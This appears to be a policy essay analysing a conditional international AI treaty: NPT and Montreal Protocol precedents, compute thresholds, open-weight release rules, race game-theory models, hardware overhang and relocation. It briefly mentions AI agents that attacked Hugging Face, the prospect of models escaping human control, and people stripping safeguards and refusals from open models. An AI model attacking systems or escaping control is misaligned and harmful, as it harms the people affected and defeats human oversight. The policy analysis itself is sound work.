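The NPT, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, explicitly treats states unequally. It recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members give up nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to pursue disarmament in good faith. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. India has never signed the treaty, largely because it objects to this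 division. Nearly every other state has, partly because a country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either.

A conditional AI treaty needn't include such a division. The Observatory's version would pause an American model and a Brazilian one on the same terms. A treaty would create the division if it exempted a joint laboratory run by the leading states, because those states would then have a lawful monopoly on the most capable AI. As with the promise to disarm, other states would have no way to enforce a promise to share that laboratory's benefits.

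China objects to a treaty that looks equal but comes with export controls. The Brussels Times observes that Amodei pairs pacing with tighter chip controls to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", so an agreement binding China would freeze the race while America was ahead. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering. Anthropic had earlier published two scenarios for 2028 and recommended the policies that would give democracies a "commanding lead". The third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is still to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

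The charge is fair about export controls, but a compute cap alone has nearly the opposite effect. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate committee that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". If both countries can reach the cap, America can't use its extra chips to train a larger model, so it loses part of its main advantage. It could still run more experiments and more copies of existing models. Export controls increase the advantage that a cap reduces, so China would have reason to accept a cap and demand looser controls in exchange.

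The rules on what states may build during a pause are just as important. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Under Plan A, the world keeps adding data centres while software progress stops. If the two shares stayed the same, the United States would end the pause with five times China's capacity and could pull ahead as soon as training resumed. But according to The Brussels Times, China may gain ground because it is adding electricity generation much faster, which would also explain why it might not want a ceiling yet.

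### What middle powers would get

The Korea Times puts the EU's share of computing capacity at about 5%, so even if every country outside the United States and China pooled its chips, they would have only about a tenth of the total. A treaty that stopped frontier training would keep them from closing the gap. Sinha says India is in third place and warns that every measure for slowing China also slows everyone else.

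Countries that do not lead in AI are not equal partners without a treaty either. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Kahn reports that the British government then began to assess how losing access to the best American models would affect Britain. The Brussels Times complains that Europe has no say, although it has the most complete set of AI rules. For such countries, a treaty that guaranteed access to approved models might be better than depending on another government's goodwill.

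The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could ask for seats on the treaty body in return for helping to enforce a compute limit, which would be difficult without them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan and South Korea produce much of the world's supply of advanced chips and memory.

In the Korea Times article, Nicolas Miailhe proposes that middle powers combine their research institutes and computing budgets in what some call a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. This would give them leverage and a role in verifying compliance. Konwinski wants a similar research commons for scientists from different institutions, though he admits it could not match the budgets of the largest companies. If such a project trained frontier models, the treaty would apply to it as to any other, but it could continue research on safety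 and on smaller models during a pause.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a better precedent for sharing benefits than the NPT. Developing countries had ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals, and from the early 1990s a fund financed by richer countries helped them switch to substitutes. An AI treaty could finance access to existing models in the same way, but it could hardly give some countries ten extra years to comply. A country that kept emitting the chemicals for a while did limited damage, whereas one dangerous model trained during a grace period might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

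### A cap on everyone or a licence for a few

The word "treaty" covers rules that would have very different effects on today's leaders.

| Rule above the limit | Who may still train | Likely effect on incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on everyone | Nobody | They can't extend their lead, but their existing models stay ahead |
| A pause for one model | Anyone whose model hasn't met the trigger | Rivals can catch up |
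| A licence | Companies the agency approves | Those that can afford to apply and wait gain an advantage |
| An exempt joint laboratory | The states that run it | They gain a monopoly |

Advocates answer the charge of capture by saying that a compute threshold binds the largest developers first. This is true of new training under any of the first three rules. But under a licence, the largest developers may also be the first to receive permission, and the rule would then protect them from competition by developers still waiting. The licensing criteria therefore need to be public and the same for all applicants, with a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal.

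A treaty should count as entrenching incumbents only if it leaves them stronger than they would be without it. Critics sometimes instead compare its rules with an open market that doesn't exist. Konwinski describes a "permissioned frontier" in which a few private companies already decide who may work with the best systems. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that the industry's present structure may itself inhibit innovation and that regulation can help companies that build on the leading models.

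The designs that do most for competition also add safety risks. If a pause stops the leader while its rivals catch up, several companies may reach the trigger instead of one, and inspectors will have more models to monitor and more trained parameters to protect from theft. A cap that stops everyone well below the trigger avoids this but preserves the incumbents' advantage. Drafters would have to trade one problem off against the other, and the leading companies would have a strong incentive to lobby them over that choice.

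## Whether a treaty would harm open models and research

Some of the cheapest alternatives to the leading companies' products are open-weight models. A treaty could restrict their developers by limiting the compute they train with, forbidding them to release certain models, or forbidding anyone to publish certain research. Developers could still train any model they like if the treaty only limited release. Limits on research would also affect people who never train large models.

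### Why a trigger may come too late

If a test shows that a closed model is dangerous, the company that runs it can add safeguards or stop selling access. A developer that has published its model's parameters can do neither, because other people already hold copies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that copies of a released model spread quickly and that retraining one to misbehave takes little expertise or money. Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt frontier training altogether, accept that governments can't stop people from using models already released. They would try only to prevent large amounts of further training on those models.

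Open models are awkward for a conditional treaty because a model can become more capable after its developer has finished it. Suppose an institute tests a model in January, finds it just below the trigger, and lets the developer publish the weights. In July someone discovers a better way to fine-tune the model, and it crosses the trigger. The treaty can then pause the developer's next model, but thousands of people already have copies of the dangerous one.

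An institute could allow for later improvements to an open model by leaving a margin. If it expected them to double the length of task a model can complete, a treaty with a 40-hour trigger would permit open release only for models that can complete tasks of up to 20 hours. Nobody knows the right margin, though, and a wide one would keep many harmless models closed.

The problem is worse if the danger is loss of control. OpenAI could presumably have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but no one could switch off every copy of a published model. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is more invasive. Advocates of a conditional treaty therefore have a good reason to support restricting open releases before any trigger is met. But if they support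 that, they can no longer say that the treaty requires little of anyone until danger appears.

### What the proposals say about release

The Existential Risk Observatory has not addressed whether a treaty would harm open models and research. Its 2024 article, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, exempts current AI and future systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling, but does not mention open models. The fuller proposal by Scholefield and colleagues has no rule on releasing parameters or publishing research. Its audits would apply to both open and closed developers once a model exceeded the compute threshold.

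An open developer might still find those audits harder to pass. The security audit is partly meant to prevent theft of a model's parameters, which an open developer publishes. The institutes must also judge the risk of malicious use, so they would presumably want to test an open model with its safeguards removed. If they found the risk unacceptable, the states would have to pause the model's development, but this would not stop the developer from releasing a finished model unless "development" includes release. The treaty's drafters would need to define the word, because a state with a strong open-model industry would read it narrowly.

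MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has no article on releasing models. A developer could train a model within the draft's compute limits and then publish it.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of release, in which a model's openness depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A treaty might, for instance, let developers publish low-risk models freely but require them to give vetted researchers access to riskier models for some months before publishing them. This would harm open research much less than a ban. But a rule that limited only open release would leave closed companies free to sell the same capabilities, adding to the concentration that critics of treaties fear.

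### What the compute limits would allow

The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. The six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

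6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3e23 FLOP,

and one with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text uses 6.3e24. Meta's Llama 3 models, released with open weights in April 2024, included two of nearly these sizes trained on about this much text.

Under MIRI's draft, the developer of the smaller model would have to report the run in advance. Scher and colleagues' later, stricter version would require inspectors from both the United States and China to be at the training facility and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. A Brazilian university, for example, would need approval from both countries to train a model small enough to run on a laptop.

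Both versions would ban the larger model, whose training compute is six times the 1e24 limit. Under that limit, a developer could train a 70-billion-parameter model on at most about 2.4 trillion tokens, less than a sixth of the text used for the larger model.

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the number has presumably grown. These models included some of the best open-weight models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3e24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5e24. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code as well as its parameters, also trained a model just over the limit in 2025. It had 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which by the formula above took roughly 1.2e24 FLOP.

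Smaller companies and well-funded academic groups can train models using between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP. On 16 H100 chips, the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 15 months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, but a group with 512 chips could finish it in two weeks. Students and hobbyists could keep training models below 1e22 FLOP, which 16 chips reach in about a week, without telling anyone.

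The Observatory's treaty could be far less intrusive or nearly as intrusive, depending on where the institutes set the threshold. Of the thresholds already proposed, 1e25 would exempt both examples from audits, while 1e21 would cover both, along with many student projects.

Compute limits hardly affect small changes to existing models. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens takes about 4.2e18 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the level at which MIRI's draft begins to require reports. A hospital could therefore still adapt an open model to its own records. Someone could also still remove a model's safeguards, and any compute limit that prevented this would also stop the hospital.

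### Small clusters of chips

In Article V, Scher and colleagues set the limit for uninspected clusters at 16 H100 chips, partly because very few individuals own that many and partly because smaller clusters would be very hard to find. But a university department might well own three standard eight-chip servers, which would count as a covered cluster if they were in the same building. Its researchers would keep the chips but might have to house them in a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

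Scher and colleagues don't consider this restriction onerous, and it probably isn't for someone running an existing model. It would affect a group that trains its own models more, since inspectors could monitor how the group used its chips and limit the speed of the connections between them.

Article V would have little effect on open models that already exist. Scher and colleagues' version allows an uninspected cluster to have up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, so its users could still run it privately.

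### Restricted research

Article VIII of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a greater threat to openness. It restricts research into better AI chips, better methods for creating frontier models, training methods that work on consumer hardware or across scattered computers, and all kinds of AI other than machine learning. The agency would classify this research as either controlled or banned. States would have to monitor controlled research, and could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research. Another article suggests that states monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who used to do banned research.

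This wording would cover much ordinary computer science. A doctoral student who found a cheaper way to train models on a gaming computer would be doing restricted research, even if her own model were tiny. Someone studying a form of AI unrelated to language models might be too.

Scher and colleagues narrowed the article to restrict only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities. They kept the ban on publishing and teaching prohibited work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the restriction must be fairly broad within AI, but they hope it will do negligible damage outside the field.

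Applications would be hard to distinguish from general advances. The transformer, for example, began as a design for machine translation. Safety research poses a similar difficulty, because a scientist who works out why a model reasons badly may also learn how to make it reason better. Neither version of Article VIII explicitly exempts safety research. The agency could make exceptions for training runs used in safety evaluations, but researchers would have to ask first.

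MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as one precedent. The act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, including private citizens. Courts have not settled whether the US Constitution permits this. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The Asilomar conference of 1975 is a gentler precedent. It led to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous genetic experiments while other work continued. But the Asilomar scientists could name the experiments they feared, while nobody knows which paper on training methods will turn out to be dangerous.

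The Observatory's treaty avoids these problems by not restricting research. As a result, algorithms keep improving and its compute threshold goes out of date. Supporters of a conditional treaty have to accept either an outdated threshold or some control over what researchers publish. Until a trigger is met, accepting an outdated threshold seems much better.

### The case for openness

The argument over open models was most intense in 2023. Amodei told the US Senate that criminals could repurpose open models for biological attacks, and Geoffrey Hinton compared publishing large models to selling nuclear weapons at an electronics shop. On the other side, the programmer Jeremy Howard warned in an essay that licensing models would concentrate power, and an open letter organised by Mozilla argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

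American policy has since moved towards openness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on encouraging open models. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) want the government to go further by buying open tools, funding their development and protecting their developers from new restrictions. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with an interest in cheap models for the start-ups it backs.

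They do, however, cite economic research worth considering, which found that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion that year. A treaty that stopped only future releases would preserve most of that saving, since people could keep using the open models they have. The loss would grow as those models fell behind the closed systems the treaty still allowed.

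The best argument for openness is that it helps outsiders study safety. Scholefield and colleagues explain that the deepest tests require access to a model's parameters and internal activity, and permission to fine-tune it. They expect only public bodies with security clearance to get this access to closed models, whereas any graduate student can have it for an open one. If a treaty ended open releases near the frontier, fewer independent scientists could check the institutes' judgements, including the judgement that a trigger had been met.

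Ramaswamy and Perault also compare open models to open-source software, whose flaws anyone can find by reading the code. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model's parameters are billions of numbers that no one can read the way they read code. Publishing them lets people run valuable experiments but doesn't make the flaws easy to see. Software users can also install a fix when someone finds a flaw, whereas a person who wants a dangerous model will keep the unfixed version.

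Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that freely available security tools help defenders also applies to open models. A small hospital could use a free model to test its network without sending confidential data to an AI company. Scher and colleagues reply that even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may have it first. Both claims can be true, and if they are, publishing a model some months after defenders get it would be better than releasing it immediately or banning it permanently.

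For poorer countries, an open model's main attraction besides price is that nobody can take it away. Washington's temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that this advantage is real. Treaty advocates worry that a developer can't recall an open model, but that is why a ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka can depend on it. The ministry still needs chips, though. MIRI's draft would generally deny AI chips to countries outside the treaty and approve sales between members, so a poor country's access to AI would depend heavily on whether it signed.

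### Marginal risk

Defenders of openness say governments should judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Suppose 10 people a year succeed at some crime using search engines and older software. If a new open model raises that number to 12, its marginal risk is two crimes a year, even if all 12 criminals used it.

Ramaswamy and Perault recount that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, applied a version of this test in its 2024 review of open models. The agency asked whether openness created risks beyond those of closed models, and concluded that the government should monitor open models but not restrict them for now. This advice is closer to a conditional treaty than Ramaswamy and Perault suggest, because monitoring makes little sense unless the government might act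 on what it finds.

The test is sensible, but its result depends on the baseline. If officials compare every new open model with the last one, each may add little risk while the total grows large. If ten releases each made an attack 10% more likely to succeed, each might pass, but together they would make success about 2.6 times as likely (1.1 to the tenth power). Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date would avoid this problem.

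Officials who use closed models as the baseline for judging open ones also need to count the loss of safeguards. A closed model may be able to explain how to make a poison but refuse to do so, and its owner can ban a customer who keeps asking. With an open model that has the same ability, someone could remove the refusal and ask in private.

Marginal risk is less useful for assessing loss of control than for assessing criminal misuse. Criminals existed before AI, so there is a record of how often they succeed without it. There is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control, so an estimate of how much one more open model adds to that risk would be about as speculative as the estimates of catastrophe that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

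### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of the gap, "at most a few months", also accounts for the access that leading companies sell, so it doesn't measure open models alone. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives no data to support it. The Centre for Future Generations reports the gap in performance rather than time, and says the best open-weight models perform about 15% worse than closed ones.

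How many months an open model lags behind the best closed models depends on both the gap in their scores and how fast the closed models are improving. A model that scores 15% lower is just over three months behind if the closed models' scores rise by 5% a month, and about eight months behind if they rise by 2%. The lag could also differ between skills, so an open model might be close to the frontier in programming and much further behind in biology or cyberattacks. The lag that should matter for a treaty is the one in whatever skill its trigger measures.

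Opponents of restrictions conclude that holding back open models delays the spread of dangerous capabilities by only months, which doesn't justify the drawbacks. Treaty advocates can argue that the same lag between closed and open models gives states time to act. If a closed model meets the trigger today and an open one can match it in six months, states have six months to act before anyone can download a model with the same dangerous capabilities. If the institutes need two months to confirm the result and governments then need three to agree on a response, one month remains. With a lag of only three months, the open model would arrive two months before the response.

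The critics' estimate describes what one country could achieve alone, and a treaty might achieve more. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too, they expect the next competitor would need a couple of years. Chinese participation matters even more for open models, because much of the supply is now Chinese. According to Ramaswamy and Perault, 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face more than 700 million times by January 2026. American restrictions alone would not affect most of those developers' tools.

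Even if open models lag closed ones by two years, a treaty that relies on compute thresholds could miss dangerous open models. Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous capability using 5e25 FLOP, and institutes audit every model above 1e25. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an open developer could reach the same capability two years later with about 5.6e24 FLOP and lawfully publish the model without an audit. The institutes could still download and test it, but by then governments could use a bad result only to decide which defences to strengthen.

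## Whether a treaty would start or speed up races

A developer that catches up two years late may only be following methods that others have published. Critics of treaties also fear that a treaty would make companies and governments develop AI faster than they would without one, which they consider worse.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued much of this case in *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She expected a pause to let unused computing power build up, drive research underground and abroad, and tempt governments to attack foreign data centres. She assumed that only some Western countries would pause and that they would not restrict chip development, because she thought nothing stronger was realistic. Several of her criticisms would not apply to a treaty that included China and covered chips. But she also opposes a global pause because, like Thierer, she fears that enforcing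 it could lead to tyranny.

Treaty advocates reply that a race already exists. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A company that pauses alone for a month today falls about a month behind. Rodriguez thinks it could fall several months behind if its rival had automated AI research, so restraint will become harder the longer everyone waits. This is a good answer to the claim that a treaty would start a race, but the existing race could still speed up.

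### When two rivals would rather stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Their preprint comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023. The model has four parameters:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is the leader's head start;
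- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

In this model, a country that pauses still pursues superintelligence, but slowly enough that its AI is certain to be safe, and one of the two countries still wins. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hits both. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% themselves after looking at several expert surveys. The New Indian Express wrongly described it as a survey median.

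A country's expected payoff is

*P* × [*s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁)*C*] + (1 − *P*) × [*s*₂(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*₂)*C*],

where *P* is its chance of winning, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the chances that its own AI and its rival's would be safe. Each *s* is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose the two countries are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Each has an even chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a country that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. If *C* is 1, the racing country's payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57. The table gives one country's payoffs for three values of *C*.

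| This country | Its rival | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.78 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.29 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.38 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better for a country whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. When *C* is 4, a country should do whatever it expects its rival to do, which they call Trust. When *C* is 12, pausing is better whatever the rival does, which they call Safe Harmony. By their formulas, Preemption gives way to Trust when *C* passes about 1.6, and Trust to Safe Harmony at about 8.9.

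The model's fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when one country is ahead of the other. If Δ is twice σ, the leader would win an equal contest 88% of the time. When *C* is 2, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, while the laggard races because it has a 38% chance of beating a paused leader. The laggard would stop only if *C* were above about 3.6. In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha draws the right lesson from this for Amodei's plan to combine slower development with tighter chip controls. Widening the gap makes the laggard less likely to win, but in the model it also makes it less willing to stop.

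A treaty would be most useful under Trust, where each country will stop if it can be sure the other has. Inspectors can give countries that assurance if they can reliably check compliance. Under Preemption, a promise to stop would not hold without penalties for breaking it, and under Safe Harmony, countries don't need such a promise.

The model's most doubtful feature is that the same 15% sets both the danger of racing and the speed a country gains from it. If racing carried a risk of only 1.5% but gave the same speed, two evenly matched countries would need to put *C* above about 25 before they could keep to a mutual pause. A government that regards human extinction as hundreds of times worse than winning is good would still stop racing, but one that thinks the risk is zero never would. The model therefore can't settle the dispute over evidence.

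The countries in this model also choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of their top speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In equilibrium, they race when this risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last.

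Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If both slowed to match safety research, their profits would grow by 10% a year, so both would do better by slowing down once the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeded about 10%. Each may still race if it expects the other to. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, even a leader that restrains itself goes some distance past the safe level, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.

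They also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They wrote about firms but think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, a conditional treaty could slow a race before its trigger is met, since its audits would reveal what each side had built but not released.

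### Whether treaty talk makes the prize look bigger

To persuade governments to sign a treaty, advocates tell them that advanced AI could be powerful enough to end the world. A general who hears this may conclude that his country should get it first. Sinha makes a similar point about politicians who describe AI as a contest with one winner, as President Trump did when he said "whoever wins AI, wins". In the Leuven model, describing AI this way amounts to setting *W* at its maximum.

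The effect is large. Two evenly matched countries can keep to a mutual pause once *C* exceeds about 0.8 if *W* is 0.7, but they need a *C* of about 1.6 if *W* is 1. Talk that convinced both governments the prize was decisive would therefore make agreement harder unless it also doubled their estimate of the danger. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of the danger are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Those are signs of concern, but they don't show how any government weighs the danger against the prize.

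A conditional treaty could make this worse when its trigger is met. Every other government would learn from an official finding that an AI system is close to escaping control that such a system can be built. In the model, less uncertainty favours racing. For two evenly matched countries with *W* at 1, halving σ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the *C* needed for each to pause regardless of the other from about 2.2 to 8.9. The finding would presumably also frighten governments. A treaty body could reduce the temptation to race by announcing the danger without publishing how the developer built the system.

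Some specialists think the language of racing is misleading. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says the phrase oversimplifies the two countries' aims, because private investment drives American AI while state planning drives China's. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would press on if America slowed down "complete BS". A government can still act as if it were in a race because it thinks the other side is racing.

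### A rush before the limit applies

A limit that will apply in two years gives companies time to act before it does. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called the climate version of this problem the green paradox. Owners of coal and oil who expect climate policy to reduce future demand may sell more now, which could increase current emissions.

Studies have found some evidence of this, but the effects are small. In "Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?" (2014), Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf examined an American programme to cut sulphur pollution that became law in 1990 and took effect in 1995. Coal prices fell in the years between, and power stations may have burned a little more coal, but the economists found no increase in the use of high-sulphur coal. In "Green Expectations" (2017), Derek Lemoine studied a climate bill that failed in the US Senate in 2010 and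 estimated that the prospect of it had raised emissions by more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, about 0.2% of the country's annual emissions.

A mine owner hurries because coal left in the ground may lose its value, whereas an AI company would hurry because the treaty might let it keep what it had already built. AI companies are also spending enormous sums to go as fast as they can, so they have less room to speed up than a partly idle mine does. They could still save time by skipping safety tests, which would be the worst way to speed up.

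Chips are easier to stockpile than training runs. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have amassed large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, which will soften the effect of new American restrictions. It is unclear whether they bought more chips because they expected the restrictions.

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 is a closer parallel to a rush to train models. The American delegation wanted to scrap ships still under construction, and counted the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* among them. Japan had commissioned the *Mutsu* less than three weeks before the conference opened, and refused to give it up. To restore the balance, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain won the right to build two new ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions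 in its notes that the finished treaty named the ships each country had to scrap.

Drafters can remove much of the reward for rushing by backdating the limit. The NPT opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after its cut-off date for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state, so no state could gain that status with a quick test. States can also agree to apply some duties provisionally from the day they sign. MIRI's draft treaty includes a milder safeguard by limiting further training of existing models. A company could keep a model it had rushed to finish but do little to improve it.

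A conditional treaty gives companies longer to prepare than an immediate ban, but they don't know when the restrictions will begin. Whether they race depends largely on what the trigger stops. If it pauses only the model that meets it, as in the Observatory's proposal, a company gains nothing by reaching the trigger first and may prefer to stay just below it. If it stops every company, as in Plan A, each one wants to be as far ahead as possible when the halt comes.

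### A jump when the pause ends

Belrose, like Bostrom, fears that AI would leap ahead when a pause ends, because developers could use all the chip improvements made during the pause at once. Engineers call this a hardware overhang. She expected the computing power a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, it would grow fourfold during a five-year pause and 16-fold during a ten-year pause.

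Better algorithms could add far more. If they became three times as efficient each year, they would be 243 times as efficient after five years. With chips four times better, the same budget would go almost a thousand times as far. This estimate is probably too high, since researchers who can't train large models would find fewer ways to improve them. But it shows that a treaty covering only chip quality would leave most of the overhang in place.

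The number of chips also matters, because the data centres built under Plan A while software progress stopped would leave enormous unused capacity for training. Governments could cap chips along with training, much as the ten-year pause proposal recommends. MIRI's draft would halt chip production at factories that inspectors can't monitor, but allow monitored factories to continue.

An overhang would make progress sudden, but it wouldn't normally carry AI further than it would have gone without the pause. If AI would have improved a thousandfold in five years anyway, a thousandfold jump just after a five-year pause leads to about the same capabilities slightly later, with five more years of safety research. Belrose answers that sudden progress is more dangerous because people can't correct each model's faults before they build the next one. She also doubts that safety researchers learn much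 without new models to study. But that doubt was about researchers confined to GPT-4, whereas a treaty adopted now would leave them with far more capable models, which still behave in ways that no one fully understands.

Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they raised the compute limit tenfold each year, a thousandfold overhang would take three years to use up. Belrose thinks they would struggle to keep to such a schedule, because ending the pause would become a political fight and countries outside the treaty would be catching up. Rodriguez describes replacing the pause with a ceiling on training compute that rises slowly from the start. That would leave less capacity idle, though better algorithms would still let developers train more capable models under the same ceiling.

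A conditional treaty does better here than an immediate one. Companies can still train and use new chips and methods as they arrive, so no overhang of unused advances builds up until the trigger is met.

### Work that moves outside the treaty

Belrose expected that if a pause covered only some countries, governments elsewhere would court AI companies, and the least cautious researchers would work for employers there, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories in the countries that paused could rent computers abroad. The companies that obeyed would tend to be the careful ones.

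American chip controls show that restrictions can leak a great deal and still have an effect. The Hindustan Times article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their AI computing power by renting it remotely, and a further fifth from smuggled chips. More than two fifths of their supply therefore comes through channels that the controls were slow to close or did not close. But after the United States tightened its rules in late 2026, Tencent's president said that training of the company's models would slow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu allegedly postponed releases.

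Treaty drafters would use access to chips to persuade states to join. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that members get technical help managing their AI systems and that they restrict non-members' access to high-end hardware, a restriction also found in MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues expect the influence of the United States and China to attract nearly every other country, with sanctions for those that refuse to join.

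The United States and China together have about nine tenths of the world's AI computing power, so if both joined, developers would have little capacity elsewhere to move to. The objection that developers would relocate would be much stronger if China stayed out. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a reader suggested that a national pause could be a stop-gap on the way to international rules. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap doesn't mean the rules will follow. *We're not ready*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more hopeful. It argues that even a weakly enforced ban on larger models, with no limits on hardware and no international agreement yet, could help by showing other countries how seriously one government took the threat, though it expresses very low confidence in this.

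A conditional treaty gives companies no reason to move abroad while training is lawful. But companies that expected the treaty to trigger a pause could prepare sites there in advance, and countries outside the treaty would have years to build their own capacity before any pause began.

### What an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down alone. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to learn from.

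ChinaTalk calls the way Chinese AI companies learn from American ones "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The best-known form is distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers. Chinese companies can also reuse techniques that American companies have proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after American laboratories have paid full price. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media paraphrased ByteDance's founder as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap, and that overtaking Claude that way would be difficult.

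The larger figure rests on several estimates. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The institute also estimates, partly from published experiments by DeepSeek, that distillation lets Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap, but ChinaTalk concedes that such evidence is scarce. Its analysis also assumes that Chinese researchers don't find better algorithms faster than Americans do. Most measurements date a model by its public release. ChinaTalk's writer thinks the true American lead is about two months longer, because American companies keep their best models to themselves for a while.

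ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. If the government limited how much compute American companies use or how far they automate research, the United States would probably lose some but not all of its lead. If the companies kept building models but released them six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the American lead might stay the same or grow.

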